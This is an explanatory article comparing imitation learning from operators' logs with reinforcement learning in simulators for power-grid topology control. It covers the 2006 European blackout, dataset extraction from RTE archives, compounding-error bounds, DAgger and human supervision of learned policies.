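# Imitating operators or training in a simulator: how learned control policies perform and earn trust

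## Control policies, operators and the two ways of training

A control policy is a rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action. A thermostat follows a simple one, turning on the boiler when the room is below 19 degrees. For larger systems, such as power grids, cars, chemical plants, cooling systems and fusion experiments, engineers now train models to serve as the rule, in two main ways. Imitation learning trains the model to reproduce an expert's actions. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, usually inside a simulator, a program that computes how the system responds to an action. The two methods need different resources and fail in different ways, and the people who work with the policies may find one kind easier to check or trust than the other.

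The high-voltage power grid is a demanding case for either method. A person in a control room, called the operator or, on some grids, the dispatcher, is responsible for it at all hours, and a mistake can spread across borders within seconds.

### A line near its limit

Every power line has a thermal limit. If the current exceeds it, the metal overheats, the line expands and sags, and current may jump to the ground. Operators therefore watch the line loading, which is the current divided by the thermal limit. A value of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the capacity free, and anything above 1 is an overload.

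An operator cannot directly reduce the power on a busy line, because electricity spreads over all the available paths according to their resistance. The flow on one line changes only when generation, demand or the network's connections change. A topology action changes the connections. Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads attach to metal bars called busbars. While the busbars are connected to each other, the substation is a single junction. If the operator separates them, with some elements on each, the junction becomes two and the current has to take other routes. Many researchers also count switching a whole line in or out as a topology action.

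Switching lines or reconfiguring busbars costs little. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) ranks the remedies for an overload from cheapest to most expensive: switching lines, splitting or coupling busbars, redispatch (instructing generators to produce more or less) and disconnecting customers. The switches are already in place and wear slowly. Circuit breakers often withstand tens of thousands of operations, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026).

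*Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid companies, describes how an operating decision went wrong that evening. The German grid company E.ON Netz had switched off a double line so that a shipyard could move a ship down the river Ems, which shifted power to other lines. Shortly after 22:05, the current on the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf passed 1,795 amperes, a line loading of about 0.9, and the neighbouring company RWE TSO telephoned to ask for urgent action. The operators at E.ON Netz decided to couple the busbars at Landesbergen. Judging from experience, they expected this to reduce the current on the line by about 80 amperes, but they didn't run a load-flow calculation, which computes how power spreads over a network. In later simulations, the coupling increased the current by 67 amperes. The line tripped,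 others followed, and by 22:10:28 the European grid had split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

The grid was already fragile before anyone touched the busbars because it no longer had N-1 security, the requirement that a grid stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Under the European Commission's guideline, which is part of European law, the elements that remain in operation must be able to accommodate the new situation without breaking a security limit. A grid can thus be insecure even with no overload. Under the guideline, such a grid is in the alert state if all limits hold but one foreseeable failure would break them and the available remedies would not suffice. UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* (2006) lists as a root cause that E.ON Netz had not checked N-1 security numerically.

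### States, actions and sequences

Researchers describe an evening like this one in terms of states, actions and policies. The state is the flow on every line, the output of every generator, the consumption at every load and the position of every switch at one moment. Coupling the busbars at Landesbergen is an action, and so is doing nothing. A policy, written π, takes the state s and returns an action a. Many learned policies instead return a probability for each possible action, written π(a|s).

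A policy can only use the information in its input. The protection equipment on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line was set to disconnect the line at 3,000 amperes at one end and 2,100 at the other. E.ON Netz said its operators did not know the lower figure, though RWE TSO maintained that it had supplied the number. A trained model could not have used that figure either if its input had lacked it.

Operating a grid is also a sequential decision problem, in which each action changes later states and choices. In 2006, changing the output of power stations might have relieved the line, and the operators had done this in similar situations before. E.ON Netz saw no immediate need for it until 22:07, and after that it would have taken too long. A method that treats each moment separately will miss this kind of mistake, because it is made earlier, when nothing seems urgent.

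### What operators do now

Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, divide the operator's decision into four steps: perceive the situation, work out what it means, explore possible actions and their consequences, and carry one out. The third step takes the most labour. According to Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, operators who see a problem coming look for solutions mostly by hand and then validate their choice in a simulation tool. They have forecasts at five-minute resolution for the next few hours and suggestions from the day-ahead planners, but no tool that proposes remedies. They use experience to pick the few options worth simulating. That experience is specific to one grid, and an operator who moves to a different system can need months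 of study to learn it.

Simulation is already part of an operator's job, and the hard part is knowing which actions to simulate. After 2006, UCTE recommended that grid companies regularly check the effect of their remedial actions by numerical simulation. These checks guard against bad actions but don't help find good ones that no one has thought of.

### Why a learned policy

Operators can rely on experience as long as the grid behaves as it used to. Wind and solar power make flows more variable and often enter the grid far from customers. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) cites projections that, in the Netherlands, energy consumption will grow by 30 per cent between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable energy sources will fall by about 40 per cent. Operators will have to intervene more often, in situations they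 have not seen before, and with fewer power stations they can turn up or down.

Topology actions are an obvious place to look for help, but there are a great many of them. With two busbars, each element in a substation can go on either bar, and half of the arrangements are mirror images of the other half. A substation with eight elements therefore has 2⁷ = 128 distinct arrangements, including unworkable ones. The number grows quickly when substations are combined. Viebahn and colleagues selected seven substations in a part of the Dutch grid and counted about 200 valid ways to reconfigure one of them, about 15,000 ways to reconfigure two, and about 600,000 ways to reconfigure three. At one second per load-flow calculation, checking all the three-substation options would take a computer about a week, and the operator may have minutes.

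Conventional optimisation has to choose discrete switch positions under the nonlinear physics of alternating current. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the grid grows. A learned policy does most of the computation in advance, during training that may take days. The trained model then returns a suggestion almost at once. The quality of that suggestion depends on what the model learned from.

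### Two ways of training

Imitation learning needs demonstrations, which are recorded pairs of a state and the action an expert took in it. For a policy that imitates operators, the grid company's logs would have to contain both the switching action and the measurements at the moment the operator chose it. Researchers have worked with such logs from the French grid. The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the expert's action from the state. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise −Σ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ) over all the recorded pairs, which amounts to giving a high probability to whatever the expert did. Behaviour cloning needs no simulator and no definition of a good outcome. However, it gives the model no credit for a different action that would have worked just as well, and the training data don't include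 the effects of the model's own actions on the grid.

Reinforcement learning requires a simulator and a reward, a number that scores each step, but no expert. The model tries actions, the simulator computes the next state, and the training program shifts the policy towards actions that raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward an hour away keeps about 89 per cent of its weight, and a reward a day away about 6 per cent. As Kelly and colleagues point out, the policy cannot be trained by trial and error on the physical grid, so everything it learns about cause and effect comes from the simulator. A person must also write the reward. If it counts only present overloads, training does not directly reward the policy for preserving N-1 security.

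Most of the grid research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid company RTE, which also launched the L2RPN (Learning to Run a Power Network) competitions that use it. Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps. By default it allows one substation change and one line switch per step, and a changed element cannot change again until a cooldown has passed. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and the run ends when any load or generator is disconnected. Van der Sar and colleagues describe how this is easier than operating a real grid. In the competitions, the simulator itself handles voltage and the balance of generation and consumption, and the basic rules are N-0, meaning the grid must survive as it stands, with no allowance for a failure that has not happened yet. Researchers can add an opponent that attacks lines, which pushes policies to act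 more cautiously, but this does not require N-1 security at every step.

### Human experts and algorithmic experts

Demonstrations can come from a human expert, here an operator, or from an algorithmic expert, a program that searches for good actions. Much of the grid research on imitation learning uses only algorithmic experts. For example, van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2020 competition design in which a program called the Tutor chose whichever of 208 actions looked best at that moment. A neural network then learned to imitate the Tutor, without any demonstrations from operators.

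An algorithmic expert can produce as many demonstrations as the available computing power allows, including for emergencies that happen on a real grid once in a decade. But it works inside a simulator, so a policy that imitates it also picks up the simulator's errors and the limits of the expert's search. This largely removes the contrast between "learning from logs" and "learning in a simulator". It is also harder to argue that operators will recognise their own practice in such a policy, because their practice was never in the data.

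Human demonstrations come from the real grid and may reflect things that no one has programmed, such as a switch that tends to stick or a neighbouring company that prefers advance notice of changes. They also include operators' mistakes. A log of 4 November 2006 would include the coupling at Landesbergen, and behaviour cloning would train the policy to copy it unless someone removed it. A simulator with an accurate model of the grid would have exposed the error at once. A simulator with the wrong protection setting for Wehrendorf might have been wrong about when the line would trip. This is a small example of the reality gap, the difference between the simulator's behaviour and the real system's.

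### What the policy may do

The way a policy was trained does not determine how much authority it gets. It may recommend actions to an operator who decides, act by itself while an operator watches and can step in, or act alone. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, makes similar distinctions: a human gatekeeper must approve before the system can proceed, a human supervisor can interrupt or override it, or it operates with no routine human involvement but within preset safety constraints.

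Most proposals for grid control rooms are for systems that recommend actions to an operator. Marot and colleagues reject a fully autonomous grid, arguing that, for now, only humans can reasonably provide the coordination, responsibility and accountability it needs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes advice that the human can accept, reject or modify, and requires even highly automated arrangements to fall back to lower levels of automation when a fault occurs. The same model can be acceptable as an adviser but dangerous when it acts alone, because an attentive operator can dismiss an occasional absurd suggestion in a few seconds, whereas an autonomous policy would carry it out.

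A comparison of the two training methods has to cover safety, auditability, trust and supervision as well as performance, which is how long a policy keeps the grid within its limits and at what cost. Safety needs separate assessment because a policy with a good average may still do something disastrous in a rare state. Auditability is whether someone other than the developer can find out why the policy chose an action. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats it as a challenge separate from success on benchmarks. Trust should be calibrated, meaning that operators' reliance on a policy matches how reliable it is in the situation at hand, but a training method could make a policy more persuasive without making it more reliable. Supervision depends on whether the operator can notice a bad action in time and still knows what to do instead. Marot and colleagues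 warn that operators who come to rely on persuasive recommendations may gradually lose that knowledge and find out only when the system fails.

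## Turning operators' logged actions into a policy

Behaviour cloning needs pairs of states and actions, but grid companies don't keep their records in that form. Control-room computers store the condition of the grid every few minutes so that staff can monitor it and study it afterwards. Turning these archives into a policy that imitates human experts takes several steps, and most of the difficult choices come before training.

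In the most detailed published attempt, *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (2017), Donnot, Guyon and colleagues wanted to train a model on the past decisions of dispatchers at RTE, the French grid operator. They had about 485,000 snapshots of the grid, taken every five minutes from November 2011 to August 2016. Each snapshot covers more than 11,000 lines, about 7,000 loads and 3,000 generators, and records the injections (the power that each generator feeds in and each load draws), the voltages and how the elements are connected. A load-flow program can compute the current on every line from these data.

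### Lining up states and actions

Researchers have to infer actions by comparing two snapshots, because the archive doesn't record the actions themselves. If a line was on the first busbar at 10:00 and on the second at 10:05, someone probably moved it in between. Operators don't make all the changes, because protection equipment opens breakers automatically, for example when lightning strikes a line. Two operations within the same five minutes look like one, and a switch that an operator opened and closed again within the interval doesn't show up at all.

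The state in each pair must be one recorded before the change. If the pairing is off by one snapshot, the input already includes the new switch positions and the reduced load on the line. The model can then do very well in testing because its input contains the answer, but it will fail in the control room, where the operator has not acted yet.

Gaps in the archive are a separate problem. According to *AC Power Flow Data in MATPOWER and QCQP Format* (2016), RTE assembles each snapshot from eight control systems, a national one for the 400 and 225 kilovolt grid and seven regional ones for the lower voltages. Processing such data can fail. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (2026) describes an archive from the Slovenian grid in which 707 of 5,136 attempted assessments, about 14 per cent, ended in errors. The failures weren't random; their causes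 included inconsistent names, calculations that did not converge and unexpected topologies. Those assessments tested stability after faults, but the same losses would probably do more harm to an imitation dataset, because a policy most needs examples of unusual switching, which was one of the reasons states were lost.

### Finding the deliberate remedies

Operators change the topology for many reasons, such as switching off a line for a maintenance crew or periodically testing that a breaker still opens. Donnot and colleagues point out that there was no central, uniform record of these reasons. A model trained on every change in the archive would partly learn to predict the maintenance schedule.

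They solved this by simulating what would have happened without the change. Their first algorithm combines the connections at time t with the injections at a later time t + h to form a counterfactual grid, then computes its flows. If this grid breaks a security limit, some topology change between t and t + h may have prevented the violation. The second algorithm lists all the changes in that interval and applies subsets of them to the counterfactual grid, looking for the smallest one that removes the violation. It stores that subset as a remedy, together with the violation and the counterfactual grid.

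Suppose demand rises between 8:00 and 10:00, and a line would have reached a loading of 1.04 by 10:00 if the 8:00 connections had stayed in place. Operators made three changes in those two hours, and the program applies each one on its own. Two of them, both breaker tests, don't change the line's loading. The third splits a substation and lowers the loading to 0.88, so the program records the split as the remedy.

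Donnot and colleagues ran both algorithms on the first six months of 2012, with 26 values of h between five minutes and 24 hours.

| Result for January to June 2012 | Number |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual grids computed | 1,163,940 |
| Unsafe counterfactual grids | 81,476 |
| Unsafe grids with a single-action remedy | 17,587 |
| Distinct remedies | 3,266 |
| Lines overloaded in at least one counterfactual grid | 2,008 |
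| Overloaded lines with at least one remedy | 964 |

Two remedies count as distinct if they relieve different lines, act on different substations or change the connections differently. The grids are far from independent, because the program compares a single evening peak with many earlier snapshots and can produce many unsafe grids from it.

The security test required only that every line stay below 95 per cent of its thermal limit with the grid intact. RTE's operators work to N-1 security, but testing for that would have taken about 10,000 times as much computation, because the program would have had to simulate the loss of each line in turn. The simplified test can therefore miss preventive actions. An operator may split a substation because the loss of one line would overload another, even though every line is currently well within its limit. If the grid would pass the simplified test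 without the split, the action never enters the dataset. Such actions could easily be the majority of what operators do for security, although the paper doesn't estimate how many the test missed.

The search was also limited to single changes. Operators had advised that they rarely need to act on several substations for security reasons, yet 78 per cent of the unsafe grids had no single-action remedy. Some of these grids may have needed a combination of changes. In other cases, the real grid at t + h may also have been above 95 per cent, because the algorithm never checks whether that grid passed the test. As printed, the second algorithm also keeps a change that removes the violation in question even if it creates another elsewhere.

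If the window h is too short, it misses actions that operators took well in advance, but if it's too long, the counterfactual grid combines peak injections with the connections from the quietest hour. Such a grid is unrealistic, and the load-flow calculation often fails to find a solution for it.

Even a good window leaves a mismatch between the state and the action. In the example above, the operator may have split the substation at 9:10, before any overload appeared, because a forecast predicted one. The training data instead pairs the split with the overloaded grid of 10:00, which no operator saw. A model trained on such pairs learns to relieve overloads with actions that operators took to prevent them, which may still work.

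The method also can't establish intent, so it counts a maintenance operation that happens to relieve a busy line as a remedy. This may be harmless, since the action would have helped, but it weakens the claim that the data show human judgement. If the log is unlabelled, even behaviour cloning needs a simulator to decide which human actions count as demonstrations, and any error in the simulator affects the selection.

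### Encoding and training

The model needs the grid's state as numbers. Donnot and colleagues considered a simple "barcode", a fixed list with one place for each load, generator, flow and voltage. But the list has to change over the years as companies build, rename and disconnect equipment. *Self-Supervised Graph Neural Networks for Full-Scale Tertiary Voltage Control* (Donon, Jamgotchian and colleagues, 2026) also uses data from RTE, but with a graph neural network, which processes the grid as a set of objects and their connections. Such a network still works when objects appear, disappear or change order.

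Actions must also be encoded. One option is to treat each of the 3,266 remedies as a category and have the model choose among them. Donnot and colleagues proposed a model that predicts only the substation where a change is worth looking for. A program would then simulate the possible configurations of that substation to choose one. This makes the learning problem much easier, but the model doesn't learn to choose the configuration itself.

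Training then minimises the behaviour cloning loss, the negative log-likelihood, as an average over the N pairs:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

A logged action adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the sum is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which operators chose each action. If operators chose an action in 70 per cent of the cases that look like s, the model gives it a probability of 0.7.

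The training loss does not depend on outcomes, so it penalizes the model as much for choosing a remedy that differs from the operator's but would have worked as for choosing an action that blacks out a city.

Rare actions are hard to learn with this loss. The French data contain about five unsafe grids for each distinct remedy, and some of those five may come from the same afternoon. The imbalance is far worse in an unfiltered log, because operators do nothing at a given substation in most five-minute intervals. A model that never acts would then be right nearly all the time. Engineers can give rare actions more weight in the loss, but the policy will then intervene more often than the operators did. The counterfactual search removes the quiet periods, but this leaves no training examples in which the right decision was to leave the grid alone. A separate method must therefore determine when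 to use the model, and Donnot and colleagues use a conventional security analysis for this.

### Knowledge outside the data

Human logs are attractive mainly because they contain operators' unwritten knowledge. For example, Donnot and colleagues note that dispatchers rarely use a breaker they know is in bad condition, and a model trained on their actions would learn to avoid it too. With an optimiser, someone would have to write that constraint down. Donnot and colleagues also hoped that a model could spread good solutions from one dispatcher to others, and that dispatchers would more readily accept actions resembling their own.

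However, the log doesn't record why operators avoided the worn breaker, so a model trained on it still learns to avoid that breaker after a crew has replaced it. An explicit constraint would be easy to delete, but to remove this learned behavior, an engineer would first have to notice it and then find the records that cause it.

An archive of grid states omits much of the information an operator uses, such as a neighbouring company's phone call asking for help or announcing a switching operation. Operators also see forecasts, which an analyst can recover only if the company stored the version shown at the time. Operators' reasons for rejecting other options would be excellent training data, but the archive shows only the option they carried out.

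*Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026), a paper on imitating an unknown expert, describes this gap with two equations. The expert acts on the full state x, so the action is u = f_u(x). The learner receives only an observation y = f_y(x), which may leave out part of x. If two situations have the same y but a telephone call in one of them led the operator to act differently, the data contain two different actions for the same observation. More data of the same kind will not resolve this, because the model can only learn how often each action occurred. It will sometimes recommend the action that the call justified when there has been no call.

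Both problems arise in emergencies, because emergencies are rare and much of the response isn't switching. *Brace for Impact* (2025) surveyed infrastructure operators about the solar storms of May and October 2024. Such storms can drive unwanted currents through power grids. Most grid operators concentrated on following the situation and mobilising staff, and made selective changes to maintenance plans and power reserves. They seem to have adjusted the grid less often in real time. The switch positions from those days would therefore capture little of what the operators did, and a policy trained on them might learn to take no action during a solar storm.

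### Mistaking a correlate for a cause

A model may also predict the operators' actions well for the wrong reason, a problem machine-learning researchers call causal confusion. For example, operators might split a substation on cold weekday mornings because heating demand loads a nearby line. In the log, high line loading coincides with cold weekday mornings, so a model can reach the same low loss by relying on the time of day instead of the loading that caused the decision. Such a model will split the substation on the morning of a public holiday, when demand is low, and fail to split it when the line becomes heavily loaded on an unusually cold evening.

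The current topology is an even easier shortcut for a model to learn. Connections usually stay the same from one snapshot to the next, so a model that predicts the next topology can achieve a very low error by copying the current one. It would score extremely well on held-out data but be of no use to an operator. The current topology still has to be part of the input, because the effect of any switching action depends on it.

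Held-out data from the same log can't reveal the confusion, because the same correlations hold there. An engineer can look for it in a simulator by changing one input at a time, for instance the clock time, while keeping all the flows fixed. If the recommended action changes, the model is using the clock. This works only for cues the engineer thinks to test. The counterfactual search of Donnot and colleagues can't reveal the confusion either, because it establishes that an action relieved a line but not what prompted the operator to act, which is what the policy has to learn.

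### When operators disagree

Donnot and colleagues assume that dispatchers' security decisions are optimal given the information they have. They model a dispatcher as choosing redispatch ρ and a topology change τ to minimise a total cost, R(ρ) + T(τ), while keeping the grid secure. If this were true and all dispatchers had the same information, they would choose differently only when remedies tied for the lowest total cost.

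Nine years later, Donon and colleagues were much less hopeful. They work on voltage control, where operators adjust setpoints and connect or disconnect equipment to keep voltages within limits, and they write that operators' behaviour varies too widely for direct imitation to be practical. They make this claim in one sentence of their introduction and give no data on how much operators differ or whether some do better than others. The claim deserves some weight because they are researchers at RTE and know the company's records. Their problem has 27 continuous and 882 discrete decision variables, so a great many combinations may be acceptable, and much of the variation could be harmless.

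*The Concept of the Deep Learning-Based System Artificial Dispatcher* (Tomin, Kurbatsky and Negnevitsky, 2018) repeats an estimate that up to half of dispatchers' actions, mainly under stress, are ineffective or badly timed. It gives no source for the figure, so the estimate is weak evidence. But even if only a tenth of the actions in a log were poor, a policy trained to match how often operators took each action would reproduce them.

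Even when operators disagree only about which of several sound actions to take, their disagreement can also damage a policy, depending on how the engineers encoded the action. Suppose half of the operators relieve an overload by moving elements 1 and 2 of a substation to the other busbar, while the other half move elements 3 and 4. If the model chooses among whole configurations, it gives each of these a probability of 0.5, and either choice works. If it predicts each element separately, all four moves get 0.5, and independent draws produce one of the two remedies only one time in eight. The other draws produce arrangements that no operator chose. A similar problem arises with continuous settings, which engineers often train with a squared error, equivalent to the same log-likelihood loss for a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width. If half of the operators raise a voltage setpoint by 2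 per cent and half lower it by 2 per cent, the model learns the average, which leaves the setpoint unchanged.

Engineers can partly remedy this by having the model choose among complete actions, or by including the operator on duty as an input so that it learns separate styles. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) uses soft labels, which credit several viable actions in a state, though its expert is an algorithm. Inverse reinforcement learning, which van der Sar and colleagues describe as the other main class of imitation learning, tries to infer the reward that the expert is maximising. That would suit operators who pursue the same goal in different ways. Maintenance work would still have to be removed from the log, or the inferred reward would favour testing breakers.

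Before using any of these, an engineer would want to know why the operators differed, but the log often doesn't show the reason. Two operators with different habits can produce the same data as one operator who acted differently on one of two days because of a phone call.

### What researchers have trained so far

Donnot and colleagues did not train a policy on the remedies they found. Instead, they trained neural networks to approximate load-flow calculations on two standard test grids, with 30 and 118 buses. The networks predicted line currents with average errors of 1.2 and 2.3 per cent, respectively, and ran about 80 and 450 times faster than the simulator. They learned from simulated data and could handle disconnected lines but not changes inside substations. The team planned to build a model that imitates dispatchers next, and then to use reinforcement learning. The paper shows that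 researchers can extract plausible human remedies from an archive, but it provides no evidence on how well a policy trained on those remedies would run a grid.

Tomin and colleagues also planned to include dispatchers' instructions and experience in their system, but did not train an imitation policy. No published study up to October 2026 appears to have trained a grid policy on operators' logged actions and then tested it, though grid companies may have tried this privately. Process plants are further along, with autopilots trained on operators' records.

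Several power grid papers describe policies that imitate algorithms, which can be confused with imitating operators' logged actions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, trained a policy by imitation on 10,433 real snapshots from the control centre of the Chinese province of Jiangsu, but the actions came from a program that tried random voltage settings in a simulator and kept those that solved the problem. de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, imitated two rule-based programs. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes earlier work on learning topology actions as using imitation targets derived from simulator outcomes.

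Donon and colleagues trained their network against a simulator because they considered imitation impractical, but their paper suggests a use for a model of operators. RTE's forecasts predict voltages poorly because they don't realistically represent the decisions operators will make. A model that predicted those decisions, including the bad ones, could improve the forecasts even if it were never used to control the grid.

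Access to data is part of the reason for the gap. By March 2025 RTE had published RTE7000, a record of the French grid's connections every five minutes from 2021 to 2023. LF Energy's *OpenSynth Expands With D-GITT & RTE7000* (2026) describes more than 300,000 files with the positions of individual breakers, and a known fault in which some elements' identifiers change over time. Researchers could extract operators' actions from such a record, but RTE removed the injections and power flows as sensitive, so outside researchers have the actions without most of the state. RTE's *structural french grid data with detailed topology time series* recommends reconstructing the injections from open aggregated data. This may give a reasonable picture of a region, but operators often split a substation because of the load on one particular line, which a reconstruction could easily get wrong. According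 to the programme of LF Energy's September summit (2026), other organisations have become interested in opening their own datasets.

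## How imitation errors accumulate over time

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on states that the expert's actions produced, but once the policy is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose operators relieve a busy line on winter mornings by splitting substation A, and a policy trained on their log splits substation B instead. The line's loading falls, so nothing looks wrong at 8:00. By 17:00 demand has risen, and with B split, the extra power flows over a line that operators have never had trouble with. The log contains no evening peak with B split, so the policy has to extrapolate. A second mistake is therefore more likely than the first was, and it would take the grid even further from anything in the log.

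This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the states seen in training and those the policy meets in use. New power lines or unusual weather can also cause a shift, but here the policy causes it. Testing on held-out days from the log can't reveal the problem, because operators produced the states on those days too. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) describes a policy trained on human driving logs that failed in long simulations despite its low imitation loss.

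More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) found with two video games in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Its demonstrations never included Mario pressed up against one, so the cloned policy often got stuck there. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, extra laps brought no improvement because nearly all of them were alike, and a good driver rarely shows how to get back from the edge of the track.

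### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π* the expert, then

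J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The proof is based on the first step where the policy's action differs from the expert's. Before that step, the policy has acted as the expert would, so it is still in familiar states and ε still describes its error rate. The error probabilities over all T steps add up to at most Tε, which bounds the chance that the policy ever differs from the expert. Once it differs, ε no longer describes its behavior, so the proof uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T. Multiplying the probability by the added cost gives T²ε.

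A day on the grid has 288 five-minute steps. If ε is 0.001, the policy has up to a 0.288 chance of disagreeing with the expert during the day, and the extra cost can reach 0.288 × 288, or about 83. If a cost of 1 means the grid spends one step outside its limits, this is almost seven hours a day on average. If errors don't compound and each mistake adds cost only in the step where it happens, the extra cost is 288 × 0.001, or about 0.29, which is less than a minute and a half. The policy's score on held-out data can be the same in both cases.

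The figure of 83 is a worst case, reached only if all the mistakes fall at the start of the day and each ruins everything that follows. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the day, the bound falls to about 42, even if each still ruins the remaining hours. Nobody can improve the general bound, however, because in some problems the cost does grow as T²ε.

Engineers can also let a grid policy act only when a line's loading exceeds a threshold. Suppose this happens in 12 of the day's 288 steps, and the error rate in those steps is still 0.001. The chance of a mistake during the day falls to 0.012. One mistake can still affect every later step that day, so the worst case is 0.012 × 288, or about 3.5. But the steps above the threshold are the difficult ones. If the policy was already making all its mistakes there, the threshold only removes decisions it was getting right, and the bound stays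 at 83. A bad action can also push more lines over the threshold, which creates more decisions.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed collecting the missing examples by letting the policy make its mistakes during training. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
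3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to the dataset and retrain on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never reach.

The resulting bound replaces one factor of T with a number u:

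J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it, ε_N is the error of the best available policy on the states collected over N rounds, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. If the expert can repair any mistake at a cost of at most 5, the main term for the grid day is 5 × 288 × 0.001, or about 1.4. DAgger can teach a policy to recover only from states in which recovery is possible. If some mistakes are beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the main term can again reach 83.

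The guarantee holds only if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT, each round has unlimited sample runs, and the loss is strongly convex, a property that makes the best policy easy to track from round to round. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that such bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data. In practice, DAgger can need far fewer rounds. In the kart game, 15 rounds produced a policy that never fell off the track. Each round used one lap of about 1,000 images, for which the human expert gave the correct steering.

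*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested whether DAgger helps merely because it supplies more data. The task was to retrieve objects from clutter, with labels from a "teacher". With 26,373 labels each, behaviour cloning succeeded in 66.7 per cent of test scenes, and training on states that the learner had reached succeeded in 87.8 per cent. Behaviour cloning with 111,555 labels reached only 78.8 per cent, so the choice of states mattered more than the number of labels in this experiment.

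DAgger helps less when a mistake barely affects later inputs. Ross and colleagues also tested it on handwriting recognition, where the model reads a word letter by letter and its previous guess is only a small part of the next input. DAgger raised the share of correctly read characters from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

### When the expert is a working operator

DAgger requires a label for every state the policy visits. For one simulated grid day, an operator would have to label 288 states, which would take nearly five hours at a minute each. Fifteen such days would take 72 hours. Topology actions would likely take longer than a minute each, because operators normally simulate them first. Labeling only the 12 steps per day above a loading threshold would reduce the total to three hours, which a grid company could probably spare.

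DAgger also needs examples from the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to, so the policy has to control either the real grid, which few companies would allow during training, or a simulator. Recording what the policy would have done while operators run the grid would not produce these examples, because the operators' actions would still determine the states. DAgger with human experts therefore depends on a simulator almost as much as reinforcement learning does, although it doesn't need a reward.

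People may also give worse labels when they aren't in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, warn that an expert who supplies actions without fully controlling the system perceives a lag, which is likely to degrade the labels and can reduce safety. This concern comes from driving and matters less when decisions are five minutes apart. The difficulty for a grid operator is instead to judge a situation that someone else's odd decisions created, without the usual phone calls and forecasts.

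In HG-DAgger, a human expert watches the policy, takes over when they judge that the system has entered an unsafe state, and hands control back once it is safe again. The program adds these corrections to the training data. It also learns a threshold for the model's uncertainty, which helps predict where the trained policy will perform badly. In simulated and real driving, HG-DAgger outperformed both DAgger and behaviour cloning. It needs fewer labels, but someone has to watch all the time, and it captures only the mistakes that this person notices. For example, an operator might let the policy split substation B at 8:00 and intervene only at 17:00. The training data would then show how to deal with the evening overload but would not mark the morning's action as wrong.

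In other variants, a program decides when the operator should step in. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), SafeDAgger uses a model that predicts whether the policy is safe, EnsembleDAgger trains several models and uses their uncertainty, and LazyDAgger alerts the operator when the learner's confidence falls below a threshold. The operator can do other work until alerted. However, a model can be wrong with high confidence in an unfamiliar state, and then the program does not alert the operator. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that a long human takeover may also move the system far from the states the policy would reach by itself, which are the states that need labels.

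DAgger isn't always worthwhile, even when labels are easy to get from an algorithmic expert. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), where the experts were optimisation programs, DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly when the expert had full information. With the other two experts, the improvement was marginal, and for one of them training took more than twice as long.

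### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the usual version of the method can do much better than the bound suggests. They analysed training with the negative log-likelihood loss and considered entire runs instead of single steps. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the expert's expected reward and the policy's is at most

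8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrated runs, |Π| the number of candidate policies and R the range of the total reward over a run. T does not appear in this formula. If the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task is, the length of the task makes no difference. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals T and the gap grows in proportion to T.

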